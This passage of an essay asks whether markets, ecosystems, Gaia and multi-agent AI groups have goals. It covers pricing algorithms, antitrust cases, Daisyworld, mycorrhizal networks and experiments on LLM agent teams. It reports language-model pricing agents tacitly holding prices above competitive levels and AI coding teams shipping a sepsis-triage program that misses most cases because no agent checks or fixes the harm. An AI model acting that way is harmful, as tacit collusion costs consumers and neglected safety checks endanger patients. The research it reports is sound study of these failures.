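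Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, extended the check to all 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then switched off learning, which froze their tables. Prices had settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The forced cut had the same effect as in the original experiment and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

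They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. The other program cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut, and prices then returned to their old level. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier. This alone does not rule out a punishment strategy, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual price, but a cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more.

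The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen this in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign of robust cooperation. But pairs with random numbers in their tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials. These random pairs took about 14 rounds to return, compared with five for trained pairs, so training made the return faster and more reliable.

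The trained programs also did badly against an opponent that does punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a simple program that charges a high price until a rival undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained programs had undercut it and permanently lost the high price.

Finally, they calculated the best plan for each program against its partner's fixed table. On average, that plan would have earned 17.5% more than the program did. A program loses money if it cuts its price once and then returns to its previous pricing rule, but it can usually gain by planning around its partner's reactions. Prices in this market stayed high largely because neither program ever tried the more profitable plans.

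This is the strongest evidence against a full strategy of punishment, because the threat of punishment does not explain why nobody deviates if a well-planned deviation would be profitable anyway. It seems to conflict with the original finding that in about half of the sessions, neither program could have improved on the prices it charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the original check covered only changes to one price at a time, whereas theirs covered whole plans. They had also trained their programs for a fixed two million rounds. When they trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

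Q-learning programs may not all keep prices high in the same way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which they do so because a price cut would set off a permanent price war, and others under which they do so without punishing price cuts. All these results concern programs that store what they learn in a table, and programs built on neural networks may learn something different.

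### What the pair has learned

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs without letting them learn. Prices had been 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and they fell to 13%. Each program's table suited only the partner it had trained with. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched programs that could still learn. The programs' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% at first, but most of it came back in less than a tenth of the original training time.

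The high price therefore depends on the two programs together more than on either one, and together they restore it after a disturbance. In this they resemble a thermostat, or even a group with a goal. But their fixed tables take only past prices into account, so if the cost of making the product rose to 2, the programs would still return to charging 1.78 and sell at a loss. If they could still learn, each would adjust its price to increase its own profit. Neither program aims at joint profit, and nothing in the pair represents it.

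### Language models, traders and petrol stations

Q-learning is too slow for many real markets. In one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds of training, which would take about eight years at one round every five minutes. Language models can start setting prices from written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that this removes the need for long training, one of the practical obstacles to collusion by earlier programs.

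In a study first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market much like Calvano's. They told programs based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they cooperate. Within 300 rounds, the programs reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected prices. A reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. In their notes for later rounds, the models often mentioned avoiding a price war.

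A language model's training text includes much about business and economics, so the model may avoid price wars because of what people have written about them rather than what happened in the simulated market. Slow exploration is a less natural explanation for this than it is for Q-learning. But a model's notes are weak evidence of what determines its prices, so researchers would still need to check how it responds to different rivals and price changes.

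More recent models also keep prices high. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms and found prices above the competitive level. Firms can also avoid competition by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models did this without communicating, each specialising in different goods.

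Laboratory markets usually contain identical or nearly identical programs, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, instructions and data. Q-learning programs coordinate badly with unfamiliar partners, so experiments with copies of one program could exaggerate the danger.

Trading is faster in financial markets, so even algorithms that learn slowly could complete millions of rounds in days. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that used Q-learning, unlike the random traders in earlier auction experiments. An informed trader that buys a lot moves the price and reveals some of what it knows, so all such traders earn more if they all trade cautiously. The programs learned to trade cautiously, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

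Dou and his co-authors found two reasons for this. When there was little random trading by others, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself. When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for that. Instead, when an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program gave it a low value in its table and rarely tried it again. The first behaviour looks like a strategy and the second like an artefact of learning, so both sides of the dispute may be right about different markets.

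Germany's petrol stations provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. They reported that profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

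The software probably weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. The price data do not show what the programs computed. They also do not show whether neighbouring stations bought them from the same supplier, which could matter a great deal in a court case.

### Why high prices are not enough in court

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires an agreement, though the agreement can be unspoken. Firms do not violate Section 1 if they watch their competitors and independently decide to charge the same high price. If two Q-learning programs have never exchanged anything but prices, there is no agreement for a court to find unless the firms' managers made one.

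The main cases so far instead concern competitors that use the same company's pricing software. Lawyers picture a possible conspiracy of this kind as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its clients as the spokes. To show that the competitors fixed prices, plaintiffs also need a rim, which is an agreement among the clients.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (9th Cir. 2025), hotel guests sued the owners of several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had all licensed software from Cendyn that recommended room prices, and according to the complaint, Cendyn's clients accepted 90% of the recommendations. But the hotels had adopted the software separately over about a decade, and the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. On appeal, the guests also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves.

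A district court in Nevada had dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld that decision. The appeals court compared the software to a market research firm hired by several hotels, which leaves each hotel free to compete and with an incentive to do so. It said its analysis might change if the software company shared clients' confidential information, and it did not rule on arrangements that bind a firm to prices set by a software company. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

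Three months later, a different appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a similar case about Cendyn's software to go ahead. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the software combined each hotel's private data on prices and occupancy with its competitors' data, and that each hotel knew the others were supplying such data. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

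The court also considered whether the hotels had acted against their own interests. Casino-hotels traditionally kept rooms cheap because guests spend money on gambling. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A hotel with empty rooms would normally lower its prices, unless it trusted its competitors not to do the same. An economist might look for tacit collusion in the same way, but the court had an alleged exchange of data to consider as well as parallel prices.

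The judges quoted a test proposed by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a "guy named Bob" could not lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably could not either. The judges decided only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. The guests still have to prove them, and the court made no finding about how the software works.

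### RealPage and the new state laws

The US government raised the same concern about pooled data in its case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued in 2024, alleging that landlords supplied confidential lease information that the software used to help them avoid competing. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

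A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026)). The Justice Department also required the company to accept a court-appointed monitor and to cooperate in the case against landlords that had used the software. One of those landlords, LivCor, received its own final consent judgment that summer. Because RealPage settled, the court never had to decide whether the company had broken the law with its software.

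A California state court had meanwhile ruled for the makers of another rental program in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*. According to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, the court did so because the program did not mix clients' confidential data.

Some states have made it easier to act against shared pricing software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses lease data from several owners. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using these methods as part of an anticompetitive agreement or pressuring another firm to adopt the recommended price. Plaintiffs' complaints also no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent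 action.

None of these measures clearly covers two firms that each develop their own program and let it learn from public prices. The programs might keep prices as high as a shared one would, but a ban on pooling data would not apply, because the firms pool no data. Extending the law to all high prices would also penalize firms that charge more because their costs have risen or because customers like their product.

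Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could obtain the programs and test them in a simulation of the market under investigation. No court can rerun a manager's decisions with a different rival, but an investigator could rerun a program thousands of times. Testing the programs with a forced price cut would not be enough, for the reasons den Boer and his co-authors gave. The investigator would also have to raise prices, introduce unfamiliar competitors and look for profitable deviations. Even if the tests showed that the programs punish price cuts, the authorities would need a law making firms responsible for what their programs had learned.

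## Ecosystems, forests and the Gaia hypothesis

A forest that burns down may grow back into much the same forest, just as two pricing programs can return to a high price after a disturbance although neither aims for it. A century ago, many ecologists took such regrowth as a sign that a forest is a living individual. Milius recounts in *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving* that a researcher could then describe an ecosystem as "maturing" into an "adult" forest without seeming odd.

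### An organism or a coincidence

The American ecologist Frederic Clements stated this view most fully in *Plant Succession* (1916). When farmers abandon a field in the eastern United States, weeds and grasses come first, then pines, and, after a century or more, oaks and hickories. Clements called the last stage the climax and thought the regional climate determined it. He regarded the sequence as the development of one organism, which "arises, grows, matures, and dies".

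Henry Gleason, another American ecologist, replied in 1926 that a plant community is "merely a coincidence". Seeds of many species reach a place, and the plants that can tolerate the conditions there survive. In Gleason's view, oaks and hickories grow together because they happen to tolerate similar conditions, not because they belong to a larger whole.

If Clements was right, the species of a community should appear and disappear together at the same points up a mountain. In the 1950s, Robert Whittaker counted trees on the slopes of the Great Smoky Mountains and found that each species became common and then rare at its own point, and that few species shared boundaries. Fossil pollen later supported Gleason too. It showed that North American trees spread north after the last ice age at different speeds and along different routes, so some familiar combinations of species are only a few thousand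 years old.

But species that share a place also affect one another. In the 1960s, Robert Paine kept removing the predatory starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, their main prey, took over the rock, and the number of species Paine was counting fell from 15 to 8. Most ecologists now hold a view somewhere between the two, in which the members of a community affect one another strongly but can also live in other combinations.

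Regrowth after a fire is weak evidence that a forest has a goal, since it can happen if each species just colonises the ground when conditions suit it. If the climax community were the forest's goal, the forest would have to reach it by another route when the usual one was blocked. Often it doesn't, and heath or grassland persists for centuries where people once cleared the trees.

### Gaia and the charge of purpose

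The British chemist James Lovelock extended the idea of a living whole to the planet. In the 1970s, he and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that life keeps the Earth's surface and atmosphere fit for life. They called this the Gaia hypothesis, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. The sun has brightened by more than a quarter since the Earth formed, yet the oceans have neither boiled away nor stayed frozen, and Lovelock thought organisms were part of the reason.

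The title of a 1974 paper by Lovelock and Margulis described this regulation as "by and for the biosphere". The word "for" drew most of the criticism. The biologist Ford Doolittle argued in "Is Nature Really Motherly?" (1981) that organisms cannot foresee what the planet will need, and that natural selection could not have produced a system for regulating the planet. Selection needs a population whose members compete and reproduce, and the Earth has no competitors or offspring. Richard Dawkins added that a plant that used energy to improve the air for everyone would lose out to one that saved the energy for itself.

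### Two colours of daisy

Lovelock invented the Daisyworld model to show that a planet can regulate itself without any foresight or planning by its organisms, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) explain in *Daisyworld*. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, set out the mathematics. Their imaginary planet has no clouds and only two species of plant. White daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50% and black daisies 25%, so black daisies are always warmer than white ones. Four equations describe what happens:

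dα/dt = α(xβ − γ)

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

σ(Tₑ + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

T = Tₑ + 20(A − a)

The first equation gives the change in α, the share of the planet that one colour of daisy covers. Daisies spread at a rate that depends on the area of bare ground (x) and their growth rate (β), and they die at the rate γ, which is 0.3. The second equation gives β, which peaks at a local temperature T of 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. The third gives the planet's temperature, Tₑ, at which the heat it radiates balances the sunlight it absorbs. S is the standard strength of sunlight, L the sun's brightness relative to that standard, σ a physical constant and A the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. The last equation gives the temperature of each colour of daisy, where a is the share of sunlight that colour reflects.

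With L at 1, the planet settles at 21.8 °C, with white daisies on about 40% of the ground and black ones on 27%. Now let the sun suddenly become 10% brighter. Before the daisies have had time to respond, the planet warms to 29.0 °C. One step of the first equation then goes like this:

| | White daisies | Black daisies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the planet | 0.402 | 0.271 |
| Local temperature | 24.6 °C | 34.6 °C |
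| Growth rate β | 0.985 | 0.52 |
| Change in one unit of time | 0.402 × (0.327 × 0.985 − 0.3) = +0.009 | 0.271 × (0.327 × 0.52 − 0.3) = −0.035 |

The planet has lost black daisies and gained a few white ones, so it reflects more sunlight, and its temperature drops to 27.2 °C. Further steps continue the cooling until the planet settles again. The same equations give these resting points for a dimmer and a brighter sun:

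| Sun's brightness | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.1 °C | 23.1 °C | 28% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 40% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 34.1 °C | 20.9 °C | 50% | 18% |

Black and white daisies can coexist only if they grow equally fast. Because black daisies are always 10 degrees warmer, this happens only when they are at 27.5 °C and the white ones are at 17.5 °C, equally far from the temperature at which daisies grow fastest. Watson and Lovelock point out that the daisies return to these temperatures after a disturbance, although no reference temperature physically exists in the system. The planet's own temperature falls slightly as the sun brightens, whereas a working thermostat would keep it steady.

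Daisyworld therefore answers the objection about foresight. It also avoids the objection about wasted effort, because a daisy's colour affects its own temperature first and the planet's as a by-product.

### Where the regulation breaks down

Regulation disappears if the daisies reflect exactly as much light as bare ground does. They then grow and die without affecting the temperature, which rises as the sun brightens, just as it would on a lifeless planet. But regulation survives some changes that look just as damaging. Watson and Lovelock let white clouds form above the black daisies, so that the black daisies cooled the planet too. The white daisies, which were colder than the black ones, died out, and the black daisies kept the temperature fairly steady on their own.

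They attribute this to the peaked growth curve. Whether daisies warm or cool the planet, they eventually push its temperature into a range where more daisies mean slower growth, and the temperature settles there. If growth kept increasing with heat, the black daisies of the original model would always outgrow the white ones and keep warming the planet.

The temperature at which daisies grow best may itself change. In 1998, David Robertson and Jonathan Robinson let the daisies evolve so that this temperature could shift towards the one they were living in. The daisies adapted to the warming and stopped counteracting it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that mutation and selection can also widen the range over which Daisyworld regulates its temperature, so the outcome depends on which traits can evolve and how far.

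Even on the original planet, daisies keep the temperature stable only up to a point. According to the equations, white daisies survive until the sun is about 56% brighter than the standard. They then die out abruptly, and the planet heats from about 31 °C to more than 60 °C. They cannot return until the sun has dimmed to about 22% above the standard, because a bare planet is much hotter than one with white daisies.

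Watson and Lovelock called the step from Daisyworld to the Earth "rather tenuous". They suggested that if organisms remove carbon dioxide from the air and are less active in a colder climate, cooling would let the gas build up and warm the planet again. However, the chemical weathering of rock also removes carbon dioxide faster in a warm climate, and would do so to some extent without life. Organisms also do not always have a stabilising effect. When microbes added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, they probably poisoned many other organisms and may have helped cause a severe ice age.

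To argue that the Earth is an agent, one would need to show that life holds some quantity near a particular value, and that when one means of holding it there fails, others take over because the quantity has drifted. List and Pettit's conditions would also require something to represent that value. In Daisyworld the only candidate is the growth curve, which describes how well daisies grow at each temperature, not a temperature for the planet to maintain.

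### Selection by persistence

Doolittle later found a way round his own objection. In "Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia" (2014), he argued that things that neither compete nor reproduce can still undergo a kind of selection, because features that help them persist become more common among the survivors.

Imagine 1,000 planets with life, half of which happen to have feedbacks that steady their climate. Suppose life dies out every hundred million years on 10% of the remaining steady planets and 20% of the remaining others. After a billion years, life remains on about 174 steady planets and 54 others. Steady planets now make up about three quarters of the planets with life, up from half, although no planet has reproduced.

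This effect is real but weaker than ordinary selection, which builds on the improvements of earlier generations. Persistence only sorts what chance has already produced, though Doolittle could reply that a biosphere that lasts longer has more time to acquire more stabilising features.

The Earth's history can't show whether life survived for billions of years through regulation or luck, because people can only exist on a planet where life has lasted long enough to produce them. Persistence doesn't imply a goal either, since granite lasts simply because it is hard to wear down. If Doolittle is right, stabilizing feedbacks may have a function in roughly the way that eyes do, which would remove the objection to Lovelock's use of "for" without making the planet an agent.

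### Trees, seedlings and shared fungi

Claims about purpose in forests now centre on underground fungal networks. Most trees live with mycorrhizal fungi, which grow in and around their roots and supply water and nutrients in exchange for sugar. One fungus can colonise several trees and so connect them in a common mycorrhizal network. The Mother Tree Project's *What is a Mother Tree?* describes large trees as hubs that use this network to "supply seedlings with the resources they need to grow". The Canadian ecologist Suzanne Simard, who leads the project, did the experiment that made the idea famous.

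In *Net Transfer of Carbon between Ectomycorrhizal Tree Species in the Field*, Simard, Jones, Durall and colleagues (1997) studied young paper birches and Douglas firs that shared fungi. They gave each species carbon dioxide containing a different carbon isotope, then dug up the trees and measured where each isotope had gone. Carbon had moved in both directions, but the firs had a net gain averaging 6% of the carbon they had taken in through photosynthesis. Shading the firs changed the amount. Seedlings of western redcedar, which hosts a different kind of fungus, absorbed only a little of the isotopes. The researchers inferred that most of the carbon that moved between birch and fir had travelled through fungal threads.

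In *Discover*, Zimmer (1997) wrote that Simard could only conclude that the fungus "was managing the trees", taking carbon from healthy ones and pumping it to shaded ones. The researchers explained the effect of shade more simply, by differences between the source of the carbon and its destination. A shaded tree makes less sugar, so carbon may flow towards it much as water flows to a lower level.

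The cedar comparison also leaves the route uncertain, since cedars differ from firs in more than their fungi. *Reciprocal transfer of carbon isotopes between ectomycorrhizal Betula papyrifera and Pseudotsuga menziesii* (1997) describes a more direct laboratory test of Simard's, in which pairs of birch and fir seedlings grew in pouches whose pores were too fine for roots but let fungal threads through. Cutting the threads made no clear difference to how much carbon passed between the seedlings, so much of it may have gone through the soil.

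In 2023, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema reviewed the field evidence in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. Jones had been one of Simard's co-authors in 1997. They judged that two popular claims went beyond the evidence: that these networks are widespread in forests, and that seedlings do better because of resources they receive through them. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for a third claim, that mature trees preferentially send resources and warnings to their own offspring through the network. They also examined how later papers cited 18 influential field studies and reported that unsupported claims had doubled in 25 years.

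Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Re-examining the evidence for the mother tree hypothesis*, pointed out that the root tips researchers analyse contain a good deal of fungus, so labelled carbon in a seedling's roots may never have entered the seedling. They also asked what the fungus would gain, since it lives on sugar from trees and quickly converts that sugar into forms it cannot pass back. Finally, they looked at how well seedlings grow near large trees. In Swedish pine forests, young trees within 5 metres of a large tree loggers had left standing grew 24% less than those further away. When foresters dug trenches that cut off the roots of the big trees, beech and Douglas fir saplings grew faster at the same level of light.

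In *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*, Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025) objected to nearly all of this. They said they had always discussed soil as a second pathway and competition as a force in forests, and that several experiments had found transferred carbon in shoots as well as roots. They also said that pines in Scandinavia need open ground, whereas the Douglas firs they study regenerate in shade. They thought poor roots could not explain why the cedars received only 18% as much carbon, because the cedars had healthy roots among those of the other trees. They criticised the citation analysis for counting each year after publication separately, which turned 18 papers into 273 data points, and for leaving out studies of how older trees help seedlings establish.

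Some of these replies are strong, particularly the one about Scandinavian pines, and a flawed count of citations would not affect whether the networks exist. But the replies don't support the weakest claim. Simard and her co-authors call kin recognition in trees a discovery and defend it on the grounds that it might lead to better forestry, while conceding that its underground mechanism remains elusive. Better forestry would not be evidence that trees favour their kin through fungi.

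Carbon can pass from one plant to another through a fungus. In a laboratory study, *Mycorrhizal network* (2025), carbon moved between pine seedlings and three kinds of orchid that shared a fungus, and the orchids always gained more carbon than they lost. Pines have no evident benefit from feeding orchids, so a transfer that benefits the receiver need not have the function of helping it. Strong evidence for large net transfers among green plants generally is still scarce, according to *Partial mycoheterotrophy in the arbuscular mycorrhizal Gentiana squarrosa* (2026).

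When insects attack one plant, others on the same fungal network may strengthen their defences, as if warned. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant-fungal networks*, examined when selection would favour such warnings. In a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, they write that selection is often more likely to favour plants that signal an attack that hasn't happened, or hide one that has, than honest ones. The neighbours may instead be detecting a cue that the victim cannot suppress, or the fungus may be alerting them to protect its own supply of sugar.

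To show that a tree nurtures its offspring, researchers would have to separate the effect of kinship from that of need. They could plant a related and an unrelated seedling beside the same tree, equally shaded and equally well connected to it by fungal threads, and see whether the related seedling received more carbon and whether the difference vanished when they cut the threads. Even a positive result would be evidence only about the tree. A forest would be a candidate for agency only if carbon reached struggling seedlings by new routes in ways that neither the trees' nor the fungi's own interests could explain.

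### Breeding a whole ecosystem

Biologists can make a small ecosystem reproduce, which they can't do with a planet, by using part of it to start another. In 2000, William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias added forest soil to pots of sterilised soil and planted a small relative of mustard in them. In one line, they started each new generation of pots with soil from the pots with the largest plants, and in another, with soil from the pots with the smallest. The plants always came from the same laboratory strain, so any lasting change had to come from the soil and the organisms in it. Milius reports that the difference between the two lines grew, shrank and grew again. Wilson thought this was how diverging complex systems should behave. Another biologist, Douglas Stoner, wondered how long the difference would last.

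Later attempts have had mixed results. Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, note that some of Swenson's control lines also improved, and that overall his communities did not differ significantly from those at the start. A more recent experiment selected soil microbes over eight generations for their effect on plant size. The plants responded, but *Multi-Generation Ecosystem Selection of Rhizosphere Microbial Communities* reports that plants in sterile soil without added microbes varied between generations in much the same way.

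*The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) combined 13 experiments that had proper controls. Selection moved the chosen trait about 28% further than random choice did, but the margin of error ran from −7% to +76%. Much of the average came from one experiment, on bacteria that break down a fungicide, which found a ninefold difference. Selection worked better when experimenters had more communities to choose from and did not mix them between generations. Mixing makes communities alike, which leaves little variation to select from.

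Arias-Sánchez and colleagues tried to preserve the differences between communities. They made 29 communities of four bacterial species each, chosen from 11, and scored them on how well they broke down an industrial fluid, with a penalty if any species died out. They separated the ten best communities into their species and used these to build 29 new ones, often swapping one species for another. After 18 weekly rounds, the five best communities broke down an average of 73% of the pollutant, compared with 62% at the start and 63% when the researchers picked the parents at random.

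Most of the species had barely changed, so the selection had mainly found good combinations of them. Nearly all of the 174 possible combinations had been tried by the end, so the search had not been hard. In a separate test, a pair of species did at least as well as the winning four.

These experiments show that a community can sometimes pass on its traits when somebody copies it. Forests are rarely copied this way. Their species spread seeds and spores separately and compete with one another throughout. Gardner and Grafen argued that selection between groups does not give a group a purpose of its own while its members compete within it. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the goal. A selected community would look more like an agent if, after losing the species that best degraded the pollutant, it still broke the pollutant down by a means nobody had selected for.

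### How an ecosystem could store its past

Selection on whole communities may not be necessary for a community to become organised. Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, argued that ordinary selection on individuals can change an ecosystem in the way that learning changes a network of nerve cells. They started from Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in which the connection between two cells grows stronger the more active both are at the same time:

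Δωᵢⱼ = r xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activity of the two cells, ωᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection and r is the speed of learning. In an ecosystem, x becomes the density of a species, and ω the effect that one species has on another. Suppose two species compete for food. A mutant of the first species that avoids some of this competition will do better than others of its kind. Such mutants arise more often if the first species is common, and they gain more if the second species is common. Competition between the two therefore weakens at a rate proportional to the product of their densities. It weakens five times as fast between two species with densities of 10 each as between two with densities of 10 and 2.

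Power and colleagues also assumed that a species cannot escape competition altogether, so if it competes less with one neighbour, it must compete more with others. Species that are often abundant together then come to compete less with each other, which makes them more likely to be abundant together in future.

In one simulation, 400 species evolved in an environment that kept switching between two states, each of which favoured a different set of species. After enough evolution, the community settled into one of these two patterns even when neither environment was present. A few species from one pattern were enough to bring back the rest, and the community recovered a pattern after it had been scrambled. When the researchers changed the environment gradually from one state to the other, the community kept its old pattern well past the midpoint and then switched suddenly.

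The simulation relies on any two species competing equally strongly with each other, and on each species facing a fixed total of competition. Real ecosystems need not meet either condition. Ecologists could look for such a memory in nature by disturbing two communities with the same set of species, one whose species have long lived together and one whose species were taken from separate places. If only the first returned to its earlier composition, evolved relationships would be the likely reason.

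Even that would show that an ecosystem has a memory, but not that it has a goal. Hebb's rule reinforces whatever happens often, whether or not it is useful, and Power and colleagues stress that their ecosystem receives no reward for a useful result. In one simulation, the species evolved in a single environment, and the community kept the pattern suited to that environment after conditions changed. An agent would also need some way to tell when its memory no longer applied.

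## Groups of AI agents

People who set up a group of AI agents usually write down what it is for, whereas an ecosystem has no such record. An AI agent here is a language model that can act through software, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Such programs are customarily called agents whether or not they meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency, individually or as a group.

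In a team, one operator sets up all the agents, gives them a shared task and often puts one of them in charge of dividing it up. Like a company, the team has a written goal, a list of unfinished work and files that record its progress. It could therefore meet the conditions for being an agent by design. An observer would still need to check whether the team pursues the goal when something goes wrong, and whether the goal belongs to the team or only to the agent in charge.

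Agents with different owners also interact, for instance when several people's assistants use the same booking system. Nobody has given such a group a goal. To be an agent itself, the group would need a goal that arose from its members' interactions and that their owners' instructions don't already explain.

### When a team leaves a problem to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In each team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and handed each to a coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least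 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

No program could meet both the safety goal of catching 95% of sepsis cases and the $1,000 limit on average cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of $1,445. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14, which would leave at least half of the sepsis patients untreated. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up, and teams fell further short of the safety goal than single agents did.

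Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 on the two weaker models. In another task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the same model's results on a different task.

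Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the catch rate was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, and attempts to fix the problem accounted for most of the reduction. The evidence is limited because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, and because in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

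The attempted remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed one thing about the team and observed the result. Group chats, peer review and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

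All the agents knew the safety goal, but in many runs none of them compared the finished program with it. A stated goal does not make a team an agent unless something in the team acts on the difference between the goal and the result. The safety lead did this, so the correction came from one member with an overview. The experiment did not test whether a team would replace a lead that failed, as a company might.

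Teams also need rules for combining information. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) gave agents 16 clue cards that together ruled out all but one of 12 answers. When four workers had four different cards each, and the system checked their reports against the cards and combined them in one table, a small language model always found the answer. When three workers had only two cards each, it succeeded 26% of the time. A much larger model without these rules scored 58 points lower than the small model with them, because better reasoning could not make up for the clues it never received.

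### Ten agents and one hidden number

Agents can also share a task without having a coordinator. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025, since revised) studied such groups with a guessing game. Ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

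Suppose ten agents must each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to 203. If the agents reason identically, they will all name the same number, so their sum will always be a multiple of ten. They may alternate indefinitely between 20 each, which is too low, and 21 each, which is too high. They could succeed if seven said 20 and three said 21, but no agent knows which number it should say.

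Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had an invented persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

To find out whether a group was more than ten separate guessers, Riedl measured synergy, which is information about a future state that several parts carry jointly and no single part carries alone. Imagine a light that is on only when exactly one of two switches is up. Someone who knows the position of one switch can't tell whether the light is on, but someone who knows both can. One of the main tests compares the whole group with its members:

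S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

V is the group's error, the amount by which the sum misses the target, and each X is one agent's guess minus a tenth of the target. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If the group's present error provides 0.5 bits about its next error and each of the ten guesses provides 0.03, then S is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, a sign of synergy. If the guesses all provide the same information, and it amounts to 0.08 bits, the formula subtracts it ten times and S is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The test can therefore miss synergy when agents behave alike. Riedl also measured how well pairs of agents predicted their own next guesses and how well groups of three predicted the next error.

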